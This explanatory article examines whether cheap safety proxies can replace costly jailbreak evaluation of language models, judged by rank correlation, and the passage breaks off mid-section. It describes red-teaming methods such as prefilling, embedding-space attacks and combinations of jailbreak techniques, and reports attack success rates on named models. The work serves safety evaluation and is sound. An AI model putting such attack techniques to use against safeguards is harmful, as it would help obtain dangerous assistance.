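# Rank agreement as the test of whether a cheap safety proxy can replace costly evaluation

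## The cost of safety evaluation and the rank-agreement test

Rank agreement is the degree to which two measurements put the same items in the same order. Researchers who evaluate the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use it to decide whether a cheap test (the *proxy*) can stand in for an expensive one (the *reference evaluation*). If both tests rank a set of models from safest to least safe in nearly the same order, they conclude that the proxy can replace the reference evaluation. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that builds and studies search engines, have relied on this argument since the late 1990s and have documented many of its faults.

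### What red-teaming measures

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware. The training is incomplete, and people keep finding ways around it, known as jailbreaks. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find jailbreaks before someone else does. People do some of this by hand, and programs do much of the rest. An attack algorithm rewrites a harmful request, or adds text to it, and tries the results on the model until one works.

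Evaluators usually summarize the outcome as the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. If an attack succeeds on 120 of 300 harmful requests, the rate is 40%. A lower rate means a more robust model. The simplest baseline is *direct prompting*, in which the evaluator gives the model each harmful request unchanged. Its success rate is usually much lower than an attack's.

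An attack success rate depends heavily on how the evaluator judges responses and how many attempts are counted. In large experiments, the *judge* that decides whether a response is harmful is normally another language model, since nobody can read millions of responses. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, counted a response as harmful only if two separate judge models flagged it, which lowers the rate. But they also tried 727 variants of every request and counted the attack as successful if any one worked, which raises the rate. Some of the attack algorithms they ran would ordinarily submit only their final variant, and would then show a lower rate against the same model. Two published rates for one model can therefore differ a good deal without either being wrong.

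### Why thorough evaluation is expensive

An automated attack searches through possible prompts, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Beyer and colleagues point out that attacks that work on any model need a lot of computing for this search, while faster ones tend to suit a particular model and transfer poorly to others. An expert must still adapt the strongest attacks by hand to each new target. Large red-teaming efforts take thousands of hours on graphics processors (GPUs). The ensemble of six attacks that Beyer and colleagues assembled took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end GPU, or about six days to test one model on 300 requests.

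A developer might accept that bill once, before a major release, but evaluation has to be repeated during training, which produces a long series of saved intermediate versions called checkpoints. A safety team would like to know which checkpoint is the most robust. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe the same problem in measuring capabilities. Ideally, they write, a researcher would run every checkpoint on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but this delays training and takes computing power away from it. Larger models cost more to run, and the cost rises further when a question involves executing code, holding a long conversation or sampling many answers.

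These costs are why evaluators are interested in proxies. A proxy can be a weaker attack, a small part of a long benchmark, or a machine's judgment in place of a person's. Showing that a proxy is cheaper is easier than showing that it gives the information the reference evaluation would have provided. Rank agreement is meant to test the latter.

### The test in steps

1. The evaluator chooses a *panel*, the set of models on which to compare the two measurements.
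2. The evaluator scores every model on the panel with both the proxy and the reference evaluation. This step is expensive, since it includes the very evaluation that the proxy is meant to make unnecessary.
3. The evaluator sorts the models by each set of scores, which gives two rankings.
4. The evaluator computes a coefficient that expresses how similar the two rankings are.
5. If the coefficient is high enough, the evaluator declares the proxy adequate and from then on runs it alone.

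The risk is in the fifth step. Models on the panel already have reference scores, so the proxy is useful only for models outside it. The rank-agreement coefficient is evidence about those models only to the extent that they resemble the ones on the panel.

### Three coefficients

Evaluators commonly report one or more of three coefficients. All of them run from −1 to 1.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how well a straight line relates two sets of scores. Write x for a model's proxy score, y for its reference score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over the panel. Then:

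r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A Pearson correlation of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line. Pearson depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so it doesn't measure rank agreement. A proxy can order every model correctly and still have a mediocre Pearson correlation if the relation between its scores and those of the costly evaluation is curved.

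The *Spearman correlation* is the same calculation carried out on ranks instead of scores. When no two models tie, it reduces to a shorter formula, in which d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Because the formula squares the differences, one model that lands far from its proper place costs more than several that each slip by one.

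*Kendall's tau* looks at pairs of models. Let C be the number of pairs that both measurements put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. A panel of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so, again without ties:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

*A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) shows that τ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that both measurements order two randomly chosen models from the panel the same way. The share of pairs they order oppositely is 1 − p, or (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs are swapped, and a tau of 0 means that half are, as expected by chance.

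### An example with five models

Suppose an evaluator tests five models, A to E, with direct prompting (the proxy) and with a strong set of attacks (the reference evaluation). The safest model, which has the lowest attack success rate, gets rank 1.

| Model | Proxy rate | Reference rate | Proxy rank | Reference rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2% | 60% | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
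| C | 4% | 40% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 5% | 50% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 28% | 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Five models make ten pairs. Both measurements rank A safest and E least safe, so they agree on the seven pairs that include A or E. The remaining pairs are B–C, B–D and C–D. The proxy ranks B ahead of both C and D, but the reference evaluation ranks B behind both. The two measurements agree on the order of C and D. In total, eight pairs agree and two are swapped, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Converting τ to the fraction of swapped pairs gives (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2, which matches the count of two in ten.

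For Spearman, the squared differences add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7.

The Pearson correlation is calculated from each model's deviations from the average rates, which are 8% for the proxy and 52% for the reference evaluation. The products of these deviations add up to 990, and the squared deviations add up to 510 for the proxy and 2,680 for the reference evaluation, so r = 990/√(510 × 2,680), or about 0.85. Model E alone contributes 760 of the 990.

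The same ten numbers have produced coefficients of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6, so saying that a proxy "correlates at 0.85" means little unless the reader knows which coefficient was used. The coefficients also don't show which models the proxy gets wrong. Here, the proxy would have correctly identified the worst of the five models for a company that wanted to screen it out, but would have led a company choosing between B and C to pick the wrong one.

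### Information retrieval and the 0.9 convention

Search-engine researchers compare systems on test collections. A collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a list of topics to search for, and relevance judgments, which record whether a given document answers a given topic. The best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The judgments take the most work. In TREC's early years, the main search task alone needed about 73,000 a year, roughly 75 working days for one person, and NIST usually had a single assessor judge each topic.

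This shortcut had an obvious weakness, since people disagree widely about what is relevant. If a different assessor would have reversed the order of the competing systems, the collection would have been useless for comparing them. Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested this in an experiment outlined in her slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. NIST obtained three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from TREC-4, the fourth round of the conference. Voorhees combined these judgments in different ways, ranked the systems under each combination, and correlated the rankings. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reported that the rankings hardly changed, although the individual judgments differed substantially. NIST's slide *Consistency* gives the mean Kendall's tau as 0.938.

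NIST did similar work on question-answering systems, comparing a single judge's verdicts, which are cheap to collect, with a costlier adjudicated set drawn from several judges. The mean tau, recorded in NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, was 0.956.

Results like these led to a threshold of about 0.9. On the TREC-6 collection, Voorhees had found a tau of 0.8956 between the official judgments and an independent second set. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) argue in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* that if replacing one group of people with another gives a tau of about 0.9, then 0.9 is a reasonable minimum for any other replacement. Yilmaz and colleagues report that researchers often treat two rankings with a tau at or above this value as "effectively equivalent". They trace the phrase to Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, while others credit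 the 2000 article. Voorhees also warned in the 2001 paper that results varied widely from one assessor to the next when systems were scored only on whether they found the single best page.

Researchers soon routinely used this threshold to justify cheaper evaluation. Yilmaz and colleagues describe researchers who judged only the documents found by a single human-assisted search. Most such searches gave a tau of around 0.9 or more against the full judgments, so the researchers concluded that one search would be enough. In *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (2018), Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues described rank correlation with the full test collection as one of the main ways to evaluate low-cost methods, and Kendall's tau as the most popular coefficient.

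The justification for 0.9 was that it estimated how well the reference evaluation's rankings would agree if another competent person repeated it. The choice of judge, requests and attacks adds noise to a jailbreak evaluation, and there is no reason to expect that noise to produce the same figure. An evaluator who wants a comparable threshold would have to repeat the reference evaluation and measure how well its rankings agree. A threshold of 0.9 is also less strict than it may sound. On a panel of 33 models, the number that Beyer and colleagues tested, it allows about 26 of the 528 pairs to be in the wrong order. On a panel of five, tau cannot equal 0.9 without ties, because each swapped pair lowers it by 0.2. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) showed in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* that decisions based on such thresholds were less reliable than the field assumed.

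### The test in AI evaluation

Researchers now apply the same procedure to AI models. Beyer and colleagues use all three coefficients to compare attacks that need little compute with their ensemble. Bowyer and colleagues try to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small share of its questions, in some experiments 5%. They report Spearman and Kendall coefficients, and also the size of the prediction errors, which rank coefficients don't measure. In information retrieval itself, language models have begun to do the assessors' work. Arabzadeh and Clarke collect earlier studies that found taus between 0.86 and 0.94 against human judgments, but researchers dispute whether this justifies replacing the assessors.

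Voorhees compared two versions of the same measurement, made by people with an equal claim to be right, whereas direct prompting, the weak attack used as a safety proxy, measures something different from a sustained attack. A model may refuse every plain request but give way easily under pressure, or the reverse. If the two attacks rank a panel of models the same way, the agreement reflects how developers happened to train those models, and it could change with the next training method. Voorhees also emphasises in the slides that only comparisons between systems are meaningful, not the absolute scores. A safety team deciding whether a model is fit for release may need the absolute score.

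Even in its original setting, the result has held up only partly. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a heavily reused collection from 2019. Their new assessors agreed with the original judgments even less than Voorhees's assessors had agreed with one another, yet the tau between system rankings was 0.897, almost the same as before. But some recent retrieval models did much worse under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one set of judgments had fitted these models to the opinions of particular assessors, and conclude that a test collection can expire. Anyone reporting a high coefficient for a safety proxy therefore also needs to establish which models the two measurements agree on, which decisions that agreement is sufficient for, and how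 long it will hold.

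## Cheap proxies for jailbreak robustness and how well they rank models

Beyer and colleagues tested three attacks that need little compute as proxies for their ensemble of six that need much more. The ensemble combines a library of human-written jailbreaks with several algorithms that search for new ones. One algorithm supplies 250 of the 727 candidate prompts for each harmful request, and another only 25. They ran all the prompts on 33 open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. This took more than seven million jailbreak attempts, which would keep a single GPU busy for about 4,800 hours.

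The models were small, with fewer than 10 billion weights. Beyer and colleagues list 24 published models and checkpoints that they trained themselves from one of the 24, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The panel is therefore less varied than one would expect from 33 models.

### Three cheap attacks and the access they need

Direct prompting only requires sending the model a message and reading the reply. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's reply, as if it had already agreed, and letting the model continue. This is possible with any open model, and with closed models whose providers let users write the start of a reply. Beyer and colleagues give Anthropic's 2024 Claude models as an example.

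A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An *embedding-space attack* changes those numbers directly instead of changing the words. Only someone who has the model's weights can do this, so the attack is unrealistic against a hosted model, but it might still predict how well realistic attacks would work.

Beyer and colleagues compared each proxy with the ensemble on models from six families, including Llama 3 and Mistral. The last column below shows the share of model pairs that the proxy and the ensemble rank in opposite order, calculated from Kendall's tau and ignoring ties.

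| Proxy | Access needed | Time for 300 requests | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Ordinary chat | 5 minutes | 0.94 | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Embedding-space attack | Weights | 25 minutes | 0.90 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| Prefilling | Start of the reply | 5 minutes | 0.79 | 0.61 | 19.5% |

Beyer and colleagues don't specify in their text which coefficients belong to which of the two weaker proxies. The lowest pair is almost certainly for prefilling, because they list prefilling before embedding-space attacks when reporting the experiments and conclude that prefilling was generally the worst of the three proxies.

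Direct prompting, the simplest proxy, produced the best ranking. Its Spearman correlation was 0.94, but its Kendall's tau of 0.83 is below the 0.9 that retrieval researchers expect before they treat two rankings as equivalent. It put about one pair of models in twelve in the wrong order.

### Why direct prompting ranks well but fits a line badly

Across the six families, direct prompting generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except against models that the ensemble could break on almost every request. Plotted against the ensemble's success rate, the direct-prompting rate stays close to zero for most of the range and then climbs steeply. It can still rank the models correctly, since a model that complies with 3% of plain requests may be reliably weaker than one that complies with 1%. But a straight line fits this curve poorly, so an evaluator can't use one to estimate the ensemble's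 rate from the direct-prompting rate.

The same thing happened when Beyer and colleagues compared variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct that developers had tuned for safety, resistance to attacks or general capability. Several variants had direct-prompting rates close to zero, and direct prompting's Pearson correlation with the ensemble was only 0.62, lower than for either of the other proxies. But direct prompting matched or beat the other two proxies on both rank coefficients.

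Low compliance rates also make direct prompting sensitive to the number of requests. A model that complies with 1% of plain requests has about a 60% chance of refusing all 50 in a set, which would tie it with a model that never complies. Embedding-space attacks ranked the models better than direct prompting with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with 50 or more. Beyer and colleagues expect direct prompting to need more requests as models become more robust.

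### The headline figures

In their abstract, Beyer and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for direct prompting and embedding-space attacks together. The 0.94 belongs to direct prompting in the comparison across families, where they call its Pearson correlation small. By elimination, the 0.87 must belong to the embedding-space attacks, whose Spearman correlation in that comparison was 0.90. An evaluator therefore has to choose between the better ranking from direct prompting and the better linear fit from embedding-space attacks.

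The abstract also claims a saving of three orders of magnitude. This holds for direct prompting but not for an embedding-space attack, which takes about five seconds per request, roughly 1/350 of the ensemble's time.

Beyer and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.97 in a version of the abstract published for a 2025 workshop. On a panel of the same size, the sum of the squared rank differences is twice as large at a Spearman correlation of 0.94 as at 0.97, because 1 − ρ is proportional to that sum.

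### Choosing a checkpoint

A cheap proxy would be especially useful during safety training, when a developer has many checkpoints to compare. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for between 1 and 300 steps with circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to interrupt its own processing when it is heading towards harmful output. All three proxies had a roughly linear relation with the ensemble. Beyer and colleagues are inconsistent about which proxy did best. They report significantly higher rank correlations for direct prompting in the text, but describe all three proxies as similarly predictive in a figure caption.

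They repeated the exercise with another training method and again found high correlations, but on only four checkpoints. A random ranking would put four checkpoints in the right order one time in 24.

High agreement is also easier to reach on checkpoints from one training run than on unrelated models. If robustness rises steadily during training, sorting the checkpoints by number of steps ranks them correctly without any test. A developer needs the proxy to detect when robustness stops improving or starts to fall, and a single rank correlation for the whole run doesn't show whether it can.

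### Shared judges and a noisy reference

Some of the agreement in this study comes from using the same 300 requests and the same two judge models for both the proxies and the ensemble. If the judges tend to miss one model's harmful replies, its measured attack success rate falls in both cases, and both rankings overstate its robustness.

Noise, by contrast, lowers the coefficient. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation setups can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. The ensemble is open to the same objection. In *Fast Proxies*, Beyer and colleagues generated one reply to each candidate prompt, so there is no way to tell how many of the swapped pairs are the proxy's errors and how many would swap if someone reran the ensemble with other requests or judges.

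### FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert attacks

Large commercial models come with defences that small open models lack. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested four such commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand.

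The random search ran twice as many combinations, so it is the cheap measurement in this comparison only because it needs no expert.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Trying every combination on every request would have taken too many runs, so they also used a proxy within the test. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of another 24. They ran the full 72 requests only on combinations that passed both stages.

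Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues then compared the success rates of the two searches for each model and domain, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and a Pearson correlation of 0.95. They conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weak points that random search had exposed. The coefficients cover ten model-domain pairs, all from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is reasonable evidence that random search can find the domains where a vulnerable model is most vulnerable. It is very weak evidence that random search can rank models, because a random guess would put two models in the right order half the time.

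The two biology pairs among the ten are probably also easy to rank, which would raise the coefficient. Random search produced no universal biology jailbreak for either model, so both pairs are likely to be near the bottom of both rankings.

As in the study of open models, both searches used the same requests and the same automated judges. FAR.AI team members checked a sample of 600 replies and found that the judges had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, ranging from 11% in cyber to 33% in biology. Such an error can move a domain down both rankings at once, in which case it won't show up in the coefficient.

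The order of the domains also depends on the choice of score. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to break, at $24. The leaderboard's headline costs are the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker of finding and confirming a single universal jailbreak, correcting for near-copies. By that estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok 4.5, at $206, and chemical is the cheapest, at $102. The order of the models stayed the same under every variation Timm and colleagues tried.

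That order leaves Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied. Both have a cost of "more than $14,200" in every domain, a statistical lower bound used because the expert found no successful jailbreak. FAR.AI warns in the announcement that such a result doesn't certify a model as secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target through repeated trials, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models. The expert's 500 combinations are therefore least adequate as a reference evaluation for these two models.

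### Direct prompting on commercial models

As a baseline, Timm and colleagues also sent the four models all 360 requests ten times each with no jailbreak. They counted a model as complying with a request if any reply was harmful. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

In this small test of four models, direct prompting, the proxy that did best on open models, identified the weakest. But it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, although nearly half of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none were for GPT. The test used 360 requests, far more than the 50 that had been enough for the open models.

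Claude's score of zero means something different from an open model's zero, because Anthropic's systems blocked every plain request before the model generated any text. The score measures how well a filter recognises undisguised requests, not how the model would have replied to them. OpenAI's systems blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but few of the others, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score reflects both the filtering and the model's own replies.

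Some models released since then have low success rates even under attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If plain requests succeed even less often, as they usually do, an evaluator would need a very large number of requests to rank such models by direct prompting.

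### Scores that need no attack

Researchers have also looked for measurements that don't require a harmful reply. Li, Chen and Ho (2026), in *GRE Score*, generate synthetic text and calculate a margin between refusal scores. On eight models, they report a ranking consistent with the TrustLLM benchmark's attack-based ranking and a five- to eightfold speedup. The saving is modest compared with that of direct prompting, and eight models give only 28 pairs to compare.

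Another approach is to read the score from inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Since these differ systematically between harmful and harmless prompts, they might show how a model is going to respond before it writes a word. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, turn this idea into a Refusal Alignment Score for comparing variants of one model:

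1. They take the official, safety-trained release of a model family and average its activations over 11 harmful prompts and over 11 harmless ones. The difference between the averages, calculated for each layer, is the *refusal direction*.
2. They give a variant the harmful prompts, both plain and in jailbreak form, and measure how closely its activations point in the refusal direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They average it over a band of layers that they choose by hand.
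3. They subtract the result from the official release's own value. The difference shows how much refusal alignment the variant has lost.
4. They rescale this loss using several other variants whose attack success rates they have already measured. A rescaled loss d of about 1 is typical of a variant that complies with most harmful requests.
5. They convert d to a score between 0 and 100:

RAS = 100 / (1 + e^[5(d − 0.75)])

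A variant with d = 1 scores about 22. An official release has d = 0 by construction, so it always scores 97.7, whatever its behaviour. Huang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 11% for the official Llama release and 23% for the official Gemma release, roughly a twofold difference between models with the same score.

They tested the score on 18 variants held out from calibration, six each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The Spearman correlation was 0.851, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.94. The score ordered 127 of the 153 pairs correctly, for a tau of about 0.66. Within families, the Spearman correlation was 0.943 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.771 for Gemma, but these figures mean little with only six models per family, and the interval for Gemma runs from 0 to 1.

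The attack success rate in this comparison came from plain harmful requests, with one reply to each. In other words, Huang and colleagues validated RAS against direct prompting, which is itself a proxy for stronger attacks. Agreement weakens along such a chain. If a and b have a Spearman correlation of ρ₁, and b and c have one of ρ₂ on the same panel, then the correlation between a and c can be as low as:

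ρ₁ρ₂ − √[(1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)]

RAS has a correlation of 0.851 with direct prompting, which has a correlation of 0.94 with an ensemble of strong attacks. Given these two values, the correlation between RAS and the ensemble could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98.

The time saved is also measured against direct prompting. Scoring five Gemma variants with RAS took 392 seconds, against 31,548 for generating and judging replies, but for Llama the figures were 907 and 2,862. Neither RAS figure includes the time needed to choose layers or to measure the attack success rates used for calibration. An evaluator who first had to measure the official Llama release and its seven calibration models, at 572 seconds each, would save time only from the eleventh variant onwards. RAS also requires the weights, so an outsider cannot use it to test a closed model.

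Some individual measurements are discouraging. Two calibration models had almost the same alignment on plain harmful prompts, 0.074 and 0.064, but complied with 28% and 94% of harmful requests. Rescaling can't correct such errors within a family, because it changes the distances between scores but not their order. Huang and colleagues recommend the score for screening related checkpoints and deciding which to test properly, not as a replacement for behavioural tests.

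### Recognising harm and predicting a successful jailbreak

The refusal direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect whether the model recognises harm. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that harm recognition can be a very poor predictor of jailbreaks. They used the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly it draws on each part of a text, to train a score that separates harmful from harmless prompts. They then tested whether the score also predicted which jailbreaks would work.

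Luo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, both plain and wrapped in a jailbreak. They measured AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The jailbreak raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 5% to 27%, but it also made them harder to distinguish from harmless requests using the score, with AUROC falling from 0.936 to 0.803.

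Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. A useful score would rate the successful ones as more harmful, but the AUROC was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), far below chance. This is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of −0.56 over pairs of one success and one failure. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that a jailbreak weakens the features the model uses to recognise harm and separately changes whether it complies.

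They also simulated a filter that blocks prompts with high scores, using a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts. It stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). The filter reduced the total number of harmful replies, but most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

The reversal did not appear for a Mistral model, whose AUROC was 0.491, roughly chance. But that model complied with 68% of the plain requests, so wrapping them made little difference. Luo and colleagues also tested seven stronger attack methods. The pooled AUROC over all targets and attacks was 0.313 (interval 0.212 to 0.422). The 23 combinations behind this figure share a pool of 200 requests, and the researchers calculate that they carry about as much information as two or three independent experiments. The labels are also uncertain, because a second judge model accepted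 only 14 of the 27 successes, though the AUROC stayed at 0.220.

The activations did contain the missing information. Luo and colleagues trained a new score on the same internal features, this time with attack outcomes as labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests. The AUROC fell to 0.875 on a kind of wrapper absent from the training data, and to 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts.

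This audit ranks prompts for a given model, whereas RAS ranks models, and a score can fail at the first and still succeed at the second. Voorhees's assessors disagreed about many individual documents but still produced nearly the same ranking of search engines. Similarly, a variant's average activations may well show that it has lost most of its refusal training, even if they are useless for predicting which jailbreak will work. But the variants that Huang and colleagues tested included some whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed, and plain requests are enough to expose those. It is harder to detect a model that refuses plain requests but complies when jailbroken, and only a comparison with strong attacks can show whether RAS does so.

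## What a rank coefficient shows and what it hides

A proxy can have a high Spearman correlation with a stronger evaluation and still fail to rank similar models correctly. Direct prompting reached a correlation of 0.94 against Beyer and colleagues' ensemble of strong attacks. Suppose a proxy sorts 20 models correctly into four bands of five, from most to least robust, but orders the models within each band at random. On average, its Spearman correlation with the true order would also be 0.94, and its Kendall's tau would be 0.79. An evaluator could use it to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it would be no better than chance at ranking two models in the same band.

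The coefficient depends on the quality of the proxy, but also on the number of models on the panel, how much the models differ, how repeatable each measurement is, and whether the two measurements use the same requests or the same judge.

### Small panels

Had the evaluator tested other models, the coefficient would have come out differently. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The calculation starts with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which stretches the scale near 1, where sampling errors are lopsided. Simulations in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) support using it for rank coefficients, especially when the sample is small and the correlation strong. For the standard error of z on a panel of n models, *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives a formula that Bonett and Wright studied:

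√[(1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)]

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval. For an observed correlation of 0.94, the intervals are:

| Models on the panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.36 to 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| 33 | 0.86 to 0.97 |

These intervals assume that the models are a random sample and unrelated to one another. Nine of the 33 models in Beyer and colleagues' panel are checkpoints of one Llama model, so the panel contains less information than 33 independent models would.

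Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured this instability in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* by drawing random subsets of models and recalculating the agreement between pairs of benchmarks. On the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau approached 0.25. For one pair of well-known chatbot benchmarks, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. They advise using at least ten randomly chosen models, and preferably more. Ten is still few, since with ten models the interval for an observed coefficient of 0.94 reaches down to 0.69.

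A significance test is a poor substitute for a confidence interval, because it normally tests only whether the two rankings are related at all. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), the standard error of a rank correlation on 15 models is about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. A panel of that size is enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not a good proxy from an excellent one. On a very small panel, even perfect agreement may not be statistically significant. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives the smallest possible two-sided p-value as 2/n!, which for four models is 0.083, above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

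The test items are a sample too. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI models can predict the effects of changes at companies, compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The Spearman correlation was 0.92 (p = 0.0002), but leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

### Panels that are too varied

Models that differ greatly are easier to rank than models that are nearly alike. As a result, a correlation calculated on a varied group shrinks on a narrower one, an effect psychologists call range restriction.

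The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Assume that the reference score rises in a straight line with the proxy score, with some random scatter around the line. In the full panel, the proxy accounts for a share r² of the variance in reference scores, and scatter accounts for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only models whose proxy scores lie close together, so that the standard deviation of those scores falls to a fraction k of its former value. The variance that the proxy accounts for shrinks to r²k², but the scatter stays the same. The correlation in the narrower group is therefore:

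r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.94, halving the spread among the models lowers the correlation to 0.81, and reducing the spread to 30% of its original size lowers it to 0.64. The proxy's errors are the same size as before, but the models are closer together, so the errors change the models' order more often.

*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the same relation in reverse, as Thorndike's formula for estimating the correlation in a full group from the correlation in a selected one. According to the paper, the formula assumes a linear relation and equal scatter at all levels of the predictor. The version above also requires selection on the proxy score itself and applies to Pearson correlations. Direct prompting clearly breaks the linearity assumption, because its relation to the ensemble's success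 rate is curved. For rank coefficients, the formula is a rough guide to how far agreement may fall.

Admissions researchers usually have results only for admitted students but want to know how well a test predicts success among all applicants. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admitted the top 20% on a combination of test score and school grades. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but only 0.37 among those admitted. Part of the drop came from combining two criteria, since applicants with low test scores got in only if they had high grades. They quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the students it has let in.

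Someone validating a safety proxy faces the opposite risk, because the panel is often as varied as possible, from models that comply with almost anything to models with specialised defences, while the eventual choice may be between three similar release candidates. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) warns that in information retrieval, adding systems of widely varying quality can inflate a correlation even if the cheap judge can't separate the best ones.

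Perlitz and colleagues compared how well language-model benchmarks agree on random subsets of models and on subsets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh. Agreement was lower among neighbours, and the gap widened as the subsets got smaller. Two benchmarks almost never had the same top three models in the same order. In *RehearsalBench*, Anthropic's Sonnet model shifted the most, from second on the benchmark to fifth on real changes. The models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes were within 0.2 points of one another, so a tiny difference in score could move a model several places.

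### Errors at the top of the list

Kendall's tau gives every pair of models the same weight. An evaluator who wants the safest model cares more about the order at the top of the ranking than at the bottom, and retrieval researchers have developed coefficients that weight the top more heavily.

*Tau-AP*, which Yilmaz and colleagues introduced in 2008, goes down the proxy's ranking from second place to last. At each place i, it takes the share of the models above that really belong above, according to the reference evaluation. If C(i) is the number of those correctly placed models, then for n models:

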